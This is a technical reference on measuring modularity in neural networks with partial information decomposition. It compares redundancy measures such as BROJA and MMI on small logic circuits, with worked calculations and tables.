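This score is 0 if both parts have unique information and there is no synergy, and 1 if there is synergy but one part has no unique information. Separating a spare unit gives 0/0, since the unit has neither unique information nor synergy. If we exclude undefined results, Parity with a dead unit scores 1, as it should. In the circuit with three keys, every division is undefined, which is better than wrongly calling the circuit modular. But separating a neuron with 0.01 bits of unique information and no synergy still scores 0 and beats every other division. Requiring a minimum amount of unique information in each part would exclude such cases, but the minimum would be arbitrary.

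Whether to normalise depends on the purpose. In 2014 Griffith counted it as an advantage of his synergy-based measure that it needed no normalisation. His 2026 paper distinguishes two aims. The first is to establish how far a system resists every possible division. Divisions that separate one node from the rest then belong in the comparison, without penalty, and the result is the "minimum" information partition. The second is to find where a system divides most naturally. This requires a "modular" information partition, and Griffith refers the reader to other methods for detecting modules. By this distinction, information beyond disjoint parts is suited to the first aim, while testing whether a neural network has modules falls under the second.

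### Minimising dependence between parts

Older criteria for modules have a similar tendency to favour lopsided divisions, although they use neither synergy nor a target. They look for parts that depend on each other as little as possible. Kolchinsky and Rocha (2011), in *Prediction and Modularity in Dynamical Systems*, discuss two of them. The multi-information of a division is the sum of the parts' entropies minus the entropy of the whole:

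```
multi-information = Σ H(X_B) − H(X)
```

The sum runs over the parts B. With two parts, this is the mutual information between them, so the duck-and-shadow objection also applies to it.

The second criterion, stochastic interaction, applies to systems that change over time. It measures how much worse one can predict the system's next state X′ when each part's prediction uses only that part's own present state:

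```
stochastic interaction = Σ H(X′_B | X_B) − H(X′ | X)
```

Both quantities are zero if a single block contains the whole system, and merging two blocks never increases either of them. Minimising them therefore favours large blocks, and the undivided system always attains the minimum. This is the trivial case that CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq wanted a measure to rule out. Kolchinsky and Rocha note that earlier authors added normalising factors to penalise large blocks, but consider the justifications ad hoc.

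Their own solution is to treat a division as a model that someone has to learn from data. A model of the undivided system can represent every interaction, but it has many parameters and therefore needs many observations. Separate models of small blocks ignore interactions between blocks but are quicker to learn. After N observations, the expected prediction error beyond the unavoidable minimum is approximately

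```
stochastic interaction + d/(2N)
```

where d is the number of parameters. For a block of b on-off nodes, they count 2ᵇ(2ᵇ − 1) parameters, because each of the 2ᵇ present states needs a probability distribution over 2ᵇ next states.

This method is applied to a network of four on-off nodes, which compute OR, AND, majority and OR respectively. Nodes 1 and 2 depend only on each other, while nodes 3 and 4 also receive input from outside their pair. The best division changes as the amount of data increases. The parameter counts below follow from the formula.

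| Best division | Parameters | Range of N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 8 | up to about 3 |
| 12 / 3 / 4 | 16 | about 3 to 4 |
| 12 / 34 | 24 | about 4 to 215 |
| 1234 | 240 | above about 215 |

One can check the last switch by hand. The division 12/34 has a stochastic interaction of 0.5 bits, and the undivided system has none. The two are equally good when the penalty for the undivided system's 216 extra parameters equals the interaction lost by dividing, so 216/(2N) = 0.5 and N = 216, consistent with the reported figure. The two early switches are only illustrative, since the approximation is accurate only for large N.

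This penalty has a clearer meaning than a normalising factor. The division 12/34 is the best description over a wide range of N, which is a sensible sign of modules in a network where the two pairs interact. If two blocks are independent, dividing them loses no information and takes fewer parameters, so the undivided system never becomes the better description. But the answer depends on the amount of data and the type of model, as Kolchinsky and Rocha acknowledge. Their example uses a lookup table with a separate entry for every state, which would need a very large number of parameters to describe a neural network, so the penalty would strongly favour small blocks.

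The method doesn't transfer directly to synergy either. Stochastic interaction is exactly the error that remains when one models the blocks separately with unlimited data, so it makes sense to add a penalty for learning from limited data. Synergy doesn't in general measure that error, so a penalised synergy score would need its own derivation.

### Searching for the best division

Any score that takes the best case over all divisions also needs a way to find it. For mutual information between two parts, Hidaka and Oizumi (2017), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, show that an exact search is feasible even for large systems. Let f(S) be the mutual information between a group of units S and all the other units. This function is submodular, which means that for any two groups S and T,

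```
f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)
```

Here S ∪ T contains the units in either group, and S ∩ T contains the units in both. The property follows from a similar property of entropy. Adding a unit to a small group raises the group's entropy at least as much as adding it to a larger group that contains the small one.

Submodularity makes it possible to find the best division with Queyranne's algorithm. At each step, the algorithm finds two units, t and u, for which the best division that separates them is u alone against everything else. The best division overall is therefore either that one or one that keeps t and u together. The algorithm records the first as a candidate, merges t and u into a single unit, and repeats. With N units, the best candidate after N − 1 steps is the exact answer. The work grows with the cube of N, whereas the work of checking every division doubles with each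 extra unit. For 40 normally distributed variables, Hidaka and Oizumi estimate that checking every division would take about 123 days, compared with one second for the algorithm. With 1,000 variables, the algorithm took about 2.7 hours.

Synergy is not submodular in general, so it comes with no such guarantee. In a counterexample constructed for this reference, units 1 and 2 are copies of one fair bit, unit 3 is an independent fair bit, and the target is the XOR of units 1 and 3. Let f(S) now be the synergy between S and the other units. Then f({1}) = 0 because units 2 and 3 determine the target, and f({2}) = 0 because units 1 and 3 do. Submodularity would require f({1, 2}) to be at most f({1}) + f({2}) = 0, but it is 1 bit.

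The algorithm may still work well in practice. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2017), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, tried it on two measures that are not submodular, including stochastic interaction. It identified the best division almost perfectly in simulated networks and in recordings from monkeys' brains. They did not test synergy, so the algorithm's accuracy with synergy would still need to be checked against exhaustive search on small networks.

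A search for the division with the least information beyond its disjoint parts can reasonably start with the n divisions that separate one unit from the rest. If one of them has no synergy, the search can stop, since no division can do better. The minimum mutual information (MMI) measure, a popular measure of redundancy, makes it unnecessary to check any others. It sets redundancy to the smaller of the two parts' mutual informations with the target, so the union information is the larger of the two. That is greatest when one part contains all the units but one, so some best division under MMI always separates a single unit from the rest. This makes the search easy, but the result is useless for locating modules.

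When the units are independent of each other, Griffith's 2014 paper gives limits on the score that hold for any redundancy measure with a few widely accepted properties:

```
min I(A;B|Y) ≤ information beyond disjoint parts ≤ min I(X_k;Y | all other units)
```

The minimum on the left runs over all divisions into A and B, and the one on the right over single units. The left-hand side corresponds to no redundancy, and the right-hand side to as much redundancy as possible, as in MMI. The right-hand side takes only n calculations. The left-hand side is also tractable, because conditional mutual information between a group and its complement is submodular, for the same reason as ordinary mutual information, so Queyranne's algorithm finds the exact minimum. Units in a trained network are rarely independent, so the limits are mainly useful for simple circuits. For Parity and DoubleXor, both limits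 are 1 bit, so the redundancy measure makes no difference. For XorUnique, the limits are 0 and 1 bit, so the circuit counts either as perfectly modular or as having one bit of synergy that no division can remove, depending on the measure.

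## Choosing a redundancy measure

XorUnique counts as modular under some redundancy measures and not under others, and the same problem can arise with only two parts. The three PID equations fix the difference between redundancy and synergy but leave the size of both open. If none of the four amounts may be negative, redundancy cannot be below zero, and it must also lie between two limits that *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* derives:

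```
I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) − I(A,B;Y) ≤ R ≤ smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y)
```

These conditions allow only one value for XOR and the duplicated bit. For most circuits they allow a range of values, which can be wide enough to reverse the conclusion about modularity.

### Four definitions of redundancy

Williams and Beer's original measure considers each value of the target in turn. It calculates how much information each part provides about that value, takes the smaller of the two amounts, and averages over the values:

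```
I(A;Y=y) = Σ p(a|y) log₂ [ p(y|a) / p(y) ]      (sum over a)
R = Σ p(y) × smaller of I(A;Y=y) and I(B;Y=y)   (sum over y)
```

MMI averages before comparing, so R is the smaller of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y). It treats all the information the less informative part has about Y as redundant.

The BROJA measure of Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) starts from union information. Its premise is that what the parts provide separately should depend only on how each of them relates to the target. BROJA therefore considers every joint distribution Q that keeps A's relation to Y and B's relation to Y as they are, while allowing the relation between A and B to change. The union information is the smallest joint information that any such Q gives:

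```
I∪(A,B;Y) = min I_Q(A,B;Y)   with Q(a,y) = p(a,y) and Q(b,y) = p(b,y)
R = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) − I∪(A,B;Y)
```

Under BROJA, part A has no unique information about Y exactly when someone who sees only part B can do at least as well as someone who sees only A, in every decision whose payoff depends on Y.

The shared-exclusions measure is pointwise, which means that it assigns a value to each individual outcome before averaging. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, explain it by asking how our belief about the target changes if we know only that A = a or B = b:

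```
R = Σ p(a,b,y) log₂ [ p(y | A=a or B=b) / p(y) ]
```

Someone who observes either part knows that this "or" statement is true, so the measure defines redundancy as the information the statement gives about the target. The result can be negative, because a true statement can make the target's actual value seem less likely.

### Two separate bits and an AND gate

The two-bit copy is the earlier circuit in which A and B are independent fair bits and the target is the pair Y = (A, B).

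Suppose Y = (0, 1). Then part A must be 0, and learning that A is 0 raises the probability of (0, 1) from 1/4 to 1/2, which is 1 bit of information. Part B also provides 1 bit about this value, and each part provides 1 bit about each of the other three values, so the original measure gives 1 bit of redundancy. MMI also gives 1 bit, because each part has 1 bit of mutual information with Y. Under both measures, the synergy is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit, and neither part has any unique information.

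With BROJA, Q must preserve each part's relation to the target, so A must equal the first component of Y and B must equal the second. Only the actual distribution satisfies both conditions, so the union information is the full 2 bits. Each part has 1 bit of unique information, and redundancy and synergy are both zero. A perfectly separated pair of parts is therefore modular under BROJA, while half of its information is synergistic under MMI.

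The shared-exclusions measure falls in between. When Y = (0, 1), the statement "A = 0 or B = 1" rules out only (1, 0), so the probability of the actual value rises from 1/4 to 1/3. The redundancy is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, which leaves 0.585 unique bits for each part and 0.415 bits of synergy.

The choice matters less for other circuits. Suppose A and B are again independent fair bits, but the target Y is A AND B, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. Y is always 0 when A = 0 and is a fair coin flip when A = 1, so knowing A leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average, and I(A;Y) is 0.311 bits. B relates to Y in the same way, so the original measure and MMI both give 0.311 bits of redundancy. BROJA gives the same value because a Q in which B always equals A preserves each input's relation to Y and has only 0.311 bits of joint information, the lowest possible amount. All three measures therefore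 give no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy.

Under shared exclusions, outcomes (0, 0) and (1, 1) contribute log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits each, and the other two contribute log₂(8/9) = −0.170 bits each. The average redundancy is 0.123 bits, with 0.189 unique bits for each part and 0.311 bits of synergy.

The table compares the synergy of these circuits with that of XOR and the earlier "shared bit plus XOR" circuit, in which both parts hold the same bit of the target and the second bit can be determined only from both parts together. We calculated the synergies for this reference.

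| Circuit | Do the parts need each other? | Original measure and MMI | BROJA | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-bit copy | No | 1 | 0 | 0.415 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |
| AND | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
| XOR | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0.415 |

Only BROJA distinguishes the two-bit copy from the shared bit plus XOR. MMI can't, because it uses only the three mutual informations, which are the same in both circuits. The shared exclusions measure gives the two-bit copy as much synergy as XOR, in which neither part is useful alone.

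The low score for XOR comes from negative redundancy. Suppose A and B are both 0, so Y is 0. Observers of A and B share the knowledge that at least one of them is 0, which leaves three equally likely outcomes. Only one of these gives Y = 0, so the shared knowledge lowers its probability from 1/2 to 1/3. The redundancy is −0.585 bits, and the measure offsets this by assigning each part 0.585 bits of unique information. This is a coherent account of what two observers have in common, but it is a poor fit for a modularity test because each part gets unique information even though it reveals nothing about the target on its own.

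### How far MMI inflates synergy

We can calculate exactly how MMI's synergy differs from that of any other measure that obeys the PID equations. Let S, U_A and U_B be the other measure's values. Under MMI, the union information is the larger of the two mutual informations, so

```
MMI synergy = I(A,B;Y) − larger of I(A;Y) and I(B;Y)
            = S + smaller of U_A and U_B
```

MMI counts the smaller amount of unique information as synergy, so two modules appear less modular the more evenly they split the information about the target. If two unconnected halves of a network each supply five of ten independent target bits, the MMI synergy is five bits. If one half supplies nine bits and the other supplies one, the synergy is one bit.

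MMI also gives the highest synergy of any measure whose amounts are never negative, because it sets redundancy to its upper limit. Among nonnegative measures whose redundancy and unique information depend only on each part's own relation to the target, BROJA gives the lowest synergy. The union information of such a measure is the same for every Q that BROJA considers. It can't exceed the joint information under any Q, or synergy would be negative, so it can't exceed BROJA's minimum. The synergy from any measure in this group, including the original one, therefore lies between the BROJA and MMI values. These comparisons were derived for this reference.

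### Should separate bits have no synergy?

The case for BROJA depends partly on how much redundancy it assigns to the two-bit copy, and the correct amount is disputed. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, traces the argument to Harder and colleagues, who proposed the identity property, which says that if the target is the pair (A, B), redundancy should equal I(A;B). A weaker version, independent identity, requires only that this redundancy be zero when A and B are independent. On this view, the original measure is flawed because it counts sources as redundant when they provide the same amount of information, even if the information itself is different.

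The objection is that the target's four values could just as well be labelled 0, 1, 2 and 3, without reference to two separate bits. If Y = (0, 1), part A rules out (1, 0) and (1, 1), while part B rules out (0, 0) and (1, 0). Both rule out (1, 0), so the parts arguably share some information.

For modularity, a better argument comes from additivity, which requires the redundancy of two independent systems taken together to equal the sum of their separate redundancies. The two-bit copy can be built from two such systems. In one, A holds the target bit and B is constant, and in the other the roles are reversed. A constant part has no information to share, so each system has zero redundancy, and by additivity so does the copy. Without additivity, a researcher could find synergy between parts just by examining two unrelated jobs at the same time. This suggests that a modularity test needs a different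 interpretation of redundancy from the shared-knowledge one, though it doesn't refute that interpretation.

### Properties that conflict

No measure can have every desirable property. The main theorem of *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* states that, for every number of sources n ≥ 2, no PID can satisfy all three of these:

- **Local positivity:** none of the amounts is negative.
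- **Target chain rule:** redundancy about a pair (Y₁, Y₂) equals redundancy about Y₁ plus redundancy about Y₂ given Y₁.
- **Re-encoding invariance:** relabelling the values of a source or the target one-to-one changes nothing.

The proof uses independent fair bits A and B as the parts, with X = A XOR B and the pair (A, X) as the target. The chain rule is applied to A first. Part B carries no information about A, so the redundancy about A is zero. Once A is known, part A adds no information about X, so the redundancy about X given A is also zero, and the total is 0.

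If we start with X instead, the redundancy is zero because neither part alone provides any information about X. Once X is known, each part determines A, so they share 1 bit and the total is 1 bit. The two targets differ only in the order of their components, so re-encoding invariance requires the same total for both. Any two of the three properties can hold together.

Another theorem in the same paper shows that no measure can combine local positivity, independent identity and re-encoding invariance for three or more sources. The conflict appears when the sources are A, B and A XOR B and the target consists of all three. Each source carries 1 bit about the target, but together they carry only 2 bits, so at least one pair must overlap if no amount is negative. But the bits in every pair are independent and determine the third, so the target is a relabelled copy of each pair. Under independent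 identity, no pair can then overlap. BROJA avoids this conflict because it decomposes information from only two sources, which is enough for a modularity score based on two-way divisions.

In their March 2026 review, Liardi and colleagues checked 19 measures against 20 main properties. They found that the target chain rule conflicts with Williams and Beer's original requirements for redundancy, even with two sources. If one keeps those requirements and gives up the chain rule, the other 19 properties have no known conflict for two sources. More than two sources require giving up more properties. BROJA satisfies 16 properties, more than any other measure, but these may not include the ones a particular application needs.

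BROJA lacks target monotonicity, which requires that adding detail to the target never reduce redundancy. In the circuits above, BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy when the target is A AND B, but none when the target is the more detailed (A, B). The synergy also falls, from 0.5 bits to zero. This behaviour is defensible for a modularity test, because the bits are separate until the AND gate combines them. But a low score for a detailed target can't replace a score for the final output.

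The redundancy in AND has also attracted criticism. Kolchinsky explains that some researchers distinguish source redundancy, which comes from correlation between the sources, from mechanistic redundancy, which can exist even when the sources are independent. AND has only mechanistic redundancy. BROJA calculates this redundancy from a hypothetical distribution in which A and B always match. Liardi and colleagues report the objection that this artificially inflates the correlation between sources and overestimates redundancy. If the objection is right, BROJA also overestimates synergy in such cases.

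### Do the measures agree in practice?

Riedl and Rosas accept that some of the properties conflict, but note that many formulations agree in practical scenarios. For example, three measures give identical values for the AND gate. The formula for MMI's synergy implies that MMI matches another measure exactly when the smaller of the two parts' unique information is zero under that measure. In the AND gate, neither part has any unique information. In the two-bit copy, each part has one bit of it under BROJA, so MMI and BROJA differ by one bit.

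Redundancy measures are therefore least likely to agree when two parts have separate jobs, which is what a modularity test is supposed to detect. Even if the measures agree closely in a study of systems with highly overlapping parts, they may disagree on a modular network.

The choice of which two measures to compare also matters. In one of Riedl and Rosas's worked examples, a study of groups of language-model agents, the robustness check compares MMI with the original measure. Both give 1 bit of synergy for the two-bit copy, so their agreement can't rule out that unique information has been mistaken for synergy. Liardi and colleagues also place the two in the same tight cluster when they group measures by their properties.

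### When Gaussian variables justify MMI

Barrett introduced MMI for Gaussian systems, where it is better justified. According to Liardi and colleagues, MMI gives the same decomposition as BROJA and the original measure when there are two sources, the target is one-dimensional, and all the variables are jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them has a normal distribution.

The restriction to one dimension is essential. If Y is a single number, all of a part's information about it can be summarised as a noisy copy, Y plus independent Gaussian noise, even if the part has many units. If A's copy has less noise than B's, adding noise to A's copy produces a variable with the same relation to Y as B's copy. An observer of A can therefore do at least as well as an observer of B in any decision about Y. This means that B has no unique information under BROJA, and all of its information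 is redundant, as it is under MMI.

This argument fails when the target is two-dimensional. In an example constructed for this reference, a continuous version of the two-bit copy, Y₁ and Y₂ are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Part A is Y₁ plus independent noise with variance 1/3, and part B is Y₂ plus independent noise with the same variance. Each part carries ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit about the pair (Y₁, Y₂), but adding noise to a copy of Y₁ cannot turn it into a copy of Y₂. MMI gives 1 bit of synergy. BROJA gives none, because the parts jointly carry at least 2 bits about the target under every Q that preserves each part's relation to it.

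The Gaussian argument therefore doesn't justify using MMI when the target is a whole layer, several outputs or the joint future of two attention heads (the language-model study used MMI with this last target). It also fails for many one-dimensional targets in neural networks, such as class labels and ReLU units whose output is often exactly zero, because they aren't Gaussian.

Treating such variables as Gaussian can also hide synergy. All dependence between jointly Gaussian variables appears in their correlations, but no two of the three variables in an XOR circuit are correlated. A Gaussian model fitted to them would therefore give zero information about the target, and hence zero synergy. Riedl and Rosas say that MMI may be inappropriate for non-Gaussian variables but can still serve as an upper bound on redundancy.

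### A rule for choosing

Liardi and colleagues advise empirical researchers to start by asking what independent sources should provide, and whether negative amounts would have a sensible interpretation. They also recommend checking which kinds of variable a measure can handle, and consider continuity useful for noisy data, since it ensures that small errors in the estimated probabilities produce only small errors in the result. For a test of modularity between two parts, this advice and the circuits above suggest four requirements:

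- Parts with separate, independent jobs have zero synergy (independent identity).
- Combining unrelated jobs creates no synergy (additivity).
- No amount is negative, so that XOR receives its full bit.
- Small changes in the probabilities cause only small changes in the score (continuity).

It is reasonable to give up the target chain rule if researchers report separate scores for important outputs. Of the 19 measures the review classifies, only BROJA meets all four requirements for two sources. It is therefore the best default for discrete variables, and for continuous ones when a suitable estimator exists.

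MMI should accompany it as a second measure. It needs only the ordinary mutual informations, and its difference from BROJA equals the smaller amount of unique information under BROJA. The two scores together can distinguish cases that either one would confuse:

| BROJA synergy | MMI synergy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Each part has information of its own, and the parts rarely need each other |
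| Low | Low | At least one part adds little to what the other provides |
| High | High | The parts provide substantial information only in combination |

The remaining combination can't occur, because MMI's synergy is never lower than BROJA's. The middle row includes the spare units that gave misleading scores of zero in the search for the best division. A dead neuron has zero synergy with the rest of its layer under both measures, while a real module that supplies independent information has zero under BROJA only. Dividing BROJA's synergy by MMI's gives the earlier normalised score, S / (S + smaller of U_A and U_B). This score is 0 for the two-bit copy, 1 for AND and XOR, and undefined for a dead neuron.

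## Where low synergy and modularity disagree

With BROJA as the redundancy measure, we can test the hypothesis on circuits small enough to understand without any score.

Four of the test circuits come from Griffith's 2026 paper, which compares synergy with the measures of integrated information theory. Each circuit has two nodes, A and B, which hold one bit each. At every step the nodes update to A′ and B′ by fixed rules. KEEP retains the node's own bit, GET copies the other node's bit, XOR takes the XOR of both bits, and ZERO always outputs 0. In XOR-KEEP, for example, A follows the XOR rule and B follows KEEP. The parts are A and B, the four present states are equally likely, and the target is the whole next state (A′, B′).

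| Circuit | A′ | B′ | Signals between the nodes | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP-KEEP | A | B | None | 0 |
| GET-GET | B | A | Both directions | 0 |
| XOR-KEEP | A XOR B | B | From B to A | 0 |
| XOR-ZERO | A XOR B | 0 | From B to A | 1 |

The score is right about the first and last circuits. The two in the middle have connections between their parts but no synergy.

### Communication without synergy

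In GET-GET, the nodes swap bits at every step. All the communication is between the parts, so the circuit is about as far from modular as a circuit can be under CallumMcDougall and Bushnaq's rough definition. Yet its target is the two-bit copy with the components in reverse order, so each part has one bit of unique information and the synergy is zero.

Griffith defends this zero. He accepts that GET-GET is spatially irreducible, because each node's next value comes entirely from the other node. In terms of information, however, two separate flows account for everything, one from A and one from B, and they never combine. He argues that a brain whose two identical hemispheres only copied their states back and forth would not have a single conscious experience.

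He also thinks that a measure of irreducibility should tend to rise with complexity. The 2023 version of φ is 2 bits for GET-GET and 0 bits for AND-OR, in which each node combines both bits. Synergy reverses the order, with 0 bits for GET-GET and 1 bit for AND-OR.

This is a good account of what synergy measures, which is whether information from different parts has to be combined. But low synergy still doesn't work as a definition of modularity, because someone who studied node A alone could predict its next value no better than by tossing a coin.

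A better defence applies to feedforward networks, in which signals only pass forward from one layer to the next. Node A in Griffith's circuit is still node A after the swap, but in a feedforward network A′ and B′ would be different units in the next layer, and we could exchange their names. GET-GET would then be KEEP-KEEP, with two separate paths that cross only in the diagram, and zero would be the right answer. The objection therefore applies to recurrent networks and other systems whose parts keep their identity over time.

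### Connections that the score cannot detect

Renaming can't excuse the zero for XOR-KEEP, because A′ depends on both nodes whatever we call it. The circuit differs from KEEP-KEEP by a connection from B to A, but the two have the same score. The next states show why:

| Present state (A, B) | Next state in KEEP-KEEP | Next state in XOR-KEEP |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
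| 11 | 11 | 01 |

Swapping the labels 01 and 11 in the last column makes it identical to the middle one. The joint distribution of the parts and the target is then the same for both circuits. A measure with re-encoding invariance is unaffected by such one-to-one relabeling, so it gives both circuits the same redundancy, unique information and synergy. This is true of all 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues reviewed. For example, MMI gives both circuits 1 bit of synergy, and BROJA gives both none.

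The problem extends to every circuit that loses no information. There are 24 one-to-one maps from the four present states to the four next states. Each node's next value depends only on its own bit in just four of these maps. At least one node influences the other in the remaining 20, but BROJA gives all 24 a synergy of zero.

*Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) describes BROJA's unique information as information that an observer of one part must be able to prove she has. In XOR-KEEP, someone who sees A can prove she has it by betting on whether A′ and B′ will match, because they match exactly when A is 0. BROJA therefore assigns A one bit of unique information about the next state, even though knowing A alone doesn't help predict either A′ or B′ individually.

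XOR-ZERO has the same connection from B to A, but B doesn't keep its bit. B′ therefore can't be combined with A′ to recover A, so A alone gives no information about the next state, and the synergy is 1 bit. Making B keep its bit removes this synergy without changing the connection between the parts.

The same thing happens with other rules. By an argument constructed for this reference, BROJA's synergy is zero whenever the target reveals the state of either part. BROJA holds fixed the joint distribution of A and the target. If the target determines B, this also fixes the joint distribution of A, B and the target, so the union information must equal the total. This agrees with Griffith's values, which are 0.5 bits of synergy for AND-ZERO and none for AND-KEEP.

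Using a whole layer as the target, as Proca and colleagues did, has a serious weakness. If the first layer and the next layer both respond differently to every input, as wide layers often do, the next layer's responses only relabel the inputs. The exact synergy between two parts of the first layer about the next layer is then the same for any weights that keep those responses distinct.

One solution is to give up re-encoding invariance. Liardi and colleagues describe a proposal by Chicharro to let redundancy depend on how the target is composed, so that a pair of bits would be treated differently from a single variable with four values. None of the 19 measures works this way. A simpler solution is to stop combining the parts' futures into one target.

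### Scoring each part's future separately

When the target is A′ alone, the transfer entropy from B to A, I(B;A′|A), measures how much B tells us about A′ if we already know A. Like any conditional mutual information, it is the sum of unique information (here from B) and synergy.

Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, call the first term state-independent transfer and the second state-dependent transfer. The difference shows when we try to control A by setting B. Under the GET rule, setting B to 1 makes A′ equal 1 regardless of A. Under the XOR rule, we have to know A to choose the right value for B.

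| Circuit | Transfer from B to A | Transfer from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP-KEEP | 0 | 0 |
| GET-GET | 1 (unique) | 1 (unique) |
| XOR-KEEP | 1 (synergy) | 0 |
| XOR-ZERO | 1 (synergy) | 0 |

Only KEEP-KEEP now looks fully modular, and the two circuits with the same connection have the same transfer. The method works because it distinguishes A′ from B′. Relabelling the values of A′ still makes no difference, but the method no longer allows a relabelling that mixes A′ with B′.

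Low synergy isn't enough to establish modularity even here, since GET-GET isn't modular but has no synergy about either node's future. Unique information that one part provides about the other's future also has to count against modularity.

The total transfer entropy can be computed without a redundancy measure, so PID is not needed to detect communication in these circuits, only to describe what kind it is. Williams and Beer illustrate this with a process that copies a random input bit when its own state is 0. When its state is 1, it flips the bit with probability d and otherwise copies it. The process follows the GET rule at d = 0 and XOR at d = 1. The transfer entropy is 1 bit in both cases, but it is all unique at d = 0 and all synergistic at d = 1. At d = 0.5, by a calculation made for this reference, the transfer entropy is 0.5 bits, of which 0.19 is unique and 0.31 is synergistic.

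*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) uses a different redundancy measure and obtains the same division between state-independent and state-dependent transfer. The two measures agree because the process's own state alone carries no information about its next state, so the redundancy must be zero. In another example from the paper, one measure classifies all the transfer as state-independent and the other classifies it all as state-dependent.

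Griffith considers scoring each part separately but rejects this, partly because it can count the same synergy twice. In XOR-XOR, both nodes compute A XOR B, so the separate scores add up to 2 bits although the next state contains only 1 bit. This is a good reason not to add the scores, but they can still be reported side by side because each node does depend on the other.

We also shouldn't read transfer entropy as the amount of information that moved from one place to another. *Information Flows?* (2015) points out that transfer entropy can be positive when the information has no single origin. In XOR-KEEP, B alone gives no information about A′, so we can't say that the bit in A′ came from B. This matters less for a modularity test, because A′ is unpredictable without B whether the information comes from B alone or from A and B together.

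Integrated information decomposition handles both futures in one framework. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021) uses it to distinguish storage, in which information stays in the same part, from transfer, in which it moves to another, and from other categories such as copying and erasure. By these definitions, KEEP-KEEP has 2 bits of storage and GET-GET has 2 bits of transfer. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) divides transfer entropy according to whether the information ends up only in the receiving part or in both parts.

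The drawback of this detail is that some terms can be negative. With BROJA, XOR-KEEP has 1 bit of synergy about A′ but none about A′ and B′ together, so the additional terms for the joint future must add up to −1 bit.

### Synergy without communication

The opposite error occurs when separate modules have high synergy. Suppose module A outputs 1 if at least two of its three input bits are 1, and module B does the same with three other input bits. The six inputs are independent fair bits, and the modules are not connected to each other. If a final unit takes the XOR of their outputs, the modules have 1 bit of synergy about the final output.

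One reply is that modularity is relative to a target. If the target is the pair of module outputs, the synergy is zero. On this view, the first stage of the network is modular, and the final unit, which belongs to neither module, combines their outputs. This is a fair description of the network, but choosing that target requires knowing what the modules compute, which is usually what a researcher studying a trained network is trying to find out.

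The problem is also far from rare, because a network with several modules normally has to combine their results at some point. We calculated the synergy for four ways of combining the two outputs:

| Final output | Total information | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Both module outputs, unchanged | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| Sum (0, 1 or 2) | 1.5 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 |

Even simple addition creates synergy. Half of the time the sum is 1, which doesn't show which module produced the 1. Each module alone therefore gives half a bit of information about the sum, while the two together determine it.

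For independent modules, the chain rule gives

```
S = R + I(A;B|Y)
```

Suppose two salespeople work independently and sell amounts A and B in a day. If we know their combined sales Y and one person's sales, we can work out the other's. Their sales are therefore dependent given the total, so I(A;B|Y) is positive, and so is the synergy under any measure with nonnegative redundancy. Synergy can be zero only if the modules' results remain independent once the output is known.

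We can also construct a network with the same statistics whose parts do communicate. Let s and k be independent fair input bits. Part B outputs k and also sends it to part A, which receives s and outputs s XOR k. A final unit takes the XOR of the two parts' outputs, which recovers s. The outputs of A and B are independent fair bits and the final output is their XOR, so these three variables have the same joint distribution as in the first network. Any score calculated from them is therefore the same for both networks, even though the parts are connected in only one.

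Appealing to the target therefore doesn't justify using a score based on the final output. That score measures how a later unit combines the parts' results, whether or not the parts influenced each other earlier. To detect the coupling, we can measure how much information B adds about A once we know A's own inputs. B adds 1 bit in the second network and none in the first.

### Duplicated parts

Low synergy also fails to show that parts have different jobs. Suppose both halves of a network carry out the whole computation, so that either half alone determines the output. By Griffith's upper bound, the synergy can't exceed what either half adds once the other is known. Here that is nothing, so there is no synergy and all the information is redundant. (The droppable unit that forced a layer's score to zero is a less extreme case, since there only one of the two parts is superfluous.)

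Parts of a network that copy each other may still be separate. A person's two kidneys do the same job, but they are distinct organs, and a physician can study one without the other. Copies count as modules if modularity requires only that the parts can work independently, but not if it also requires a division of labour.

Redundant copies aren't necessarily separate, either. If GET-GET starts with both nodes in the same state, the nodes continue to exchange bits, but their values always match. Each node's own bit is then enough to predict its next one, so even the transfer entropy is zero. Williams and Beer describe a similar case, in which a process copies one of two perfectly synchronised sources. Observation alone can't show which source drives the process, and they conclude that redundant transfer calls for an intervention, such as changing only one source.

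Riedl and Rosas distinguish "integration-as-oneness", in which parts share the same information, from "integration-as-cooperation", in which they produce information jointly. The first appears as redundancy and the second as synergy, so a test for low synergy rules out only the second. In their terms, it tests whether information is local, meaning available from a single part. Redundant information is local too, because it is available from each of several parts.

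### High unique information as a stricter criterion

A natural improvement is to require high unique information in both parts, with low redundancy and synergy. The table compares three pairs of parts, A and B, where each pair jointly carries 2 bits about a target. In the specialised pair, each part holds a different target bit. In the duplicated pair, each part holds both bits. In the integrated pair, each target bit is the XOR of one bit from A and one from B.

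| Parts | Redundancy | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergy | Information left without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Duplicated | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first two rows fall in the same category when judged by low synergy, but only the first meets the stricter criterion. Divisions that only separate a spare unit from the rest also fail that criterion.

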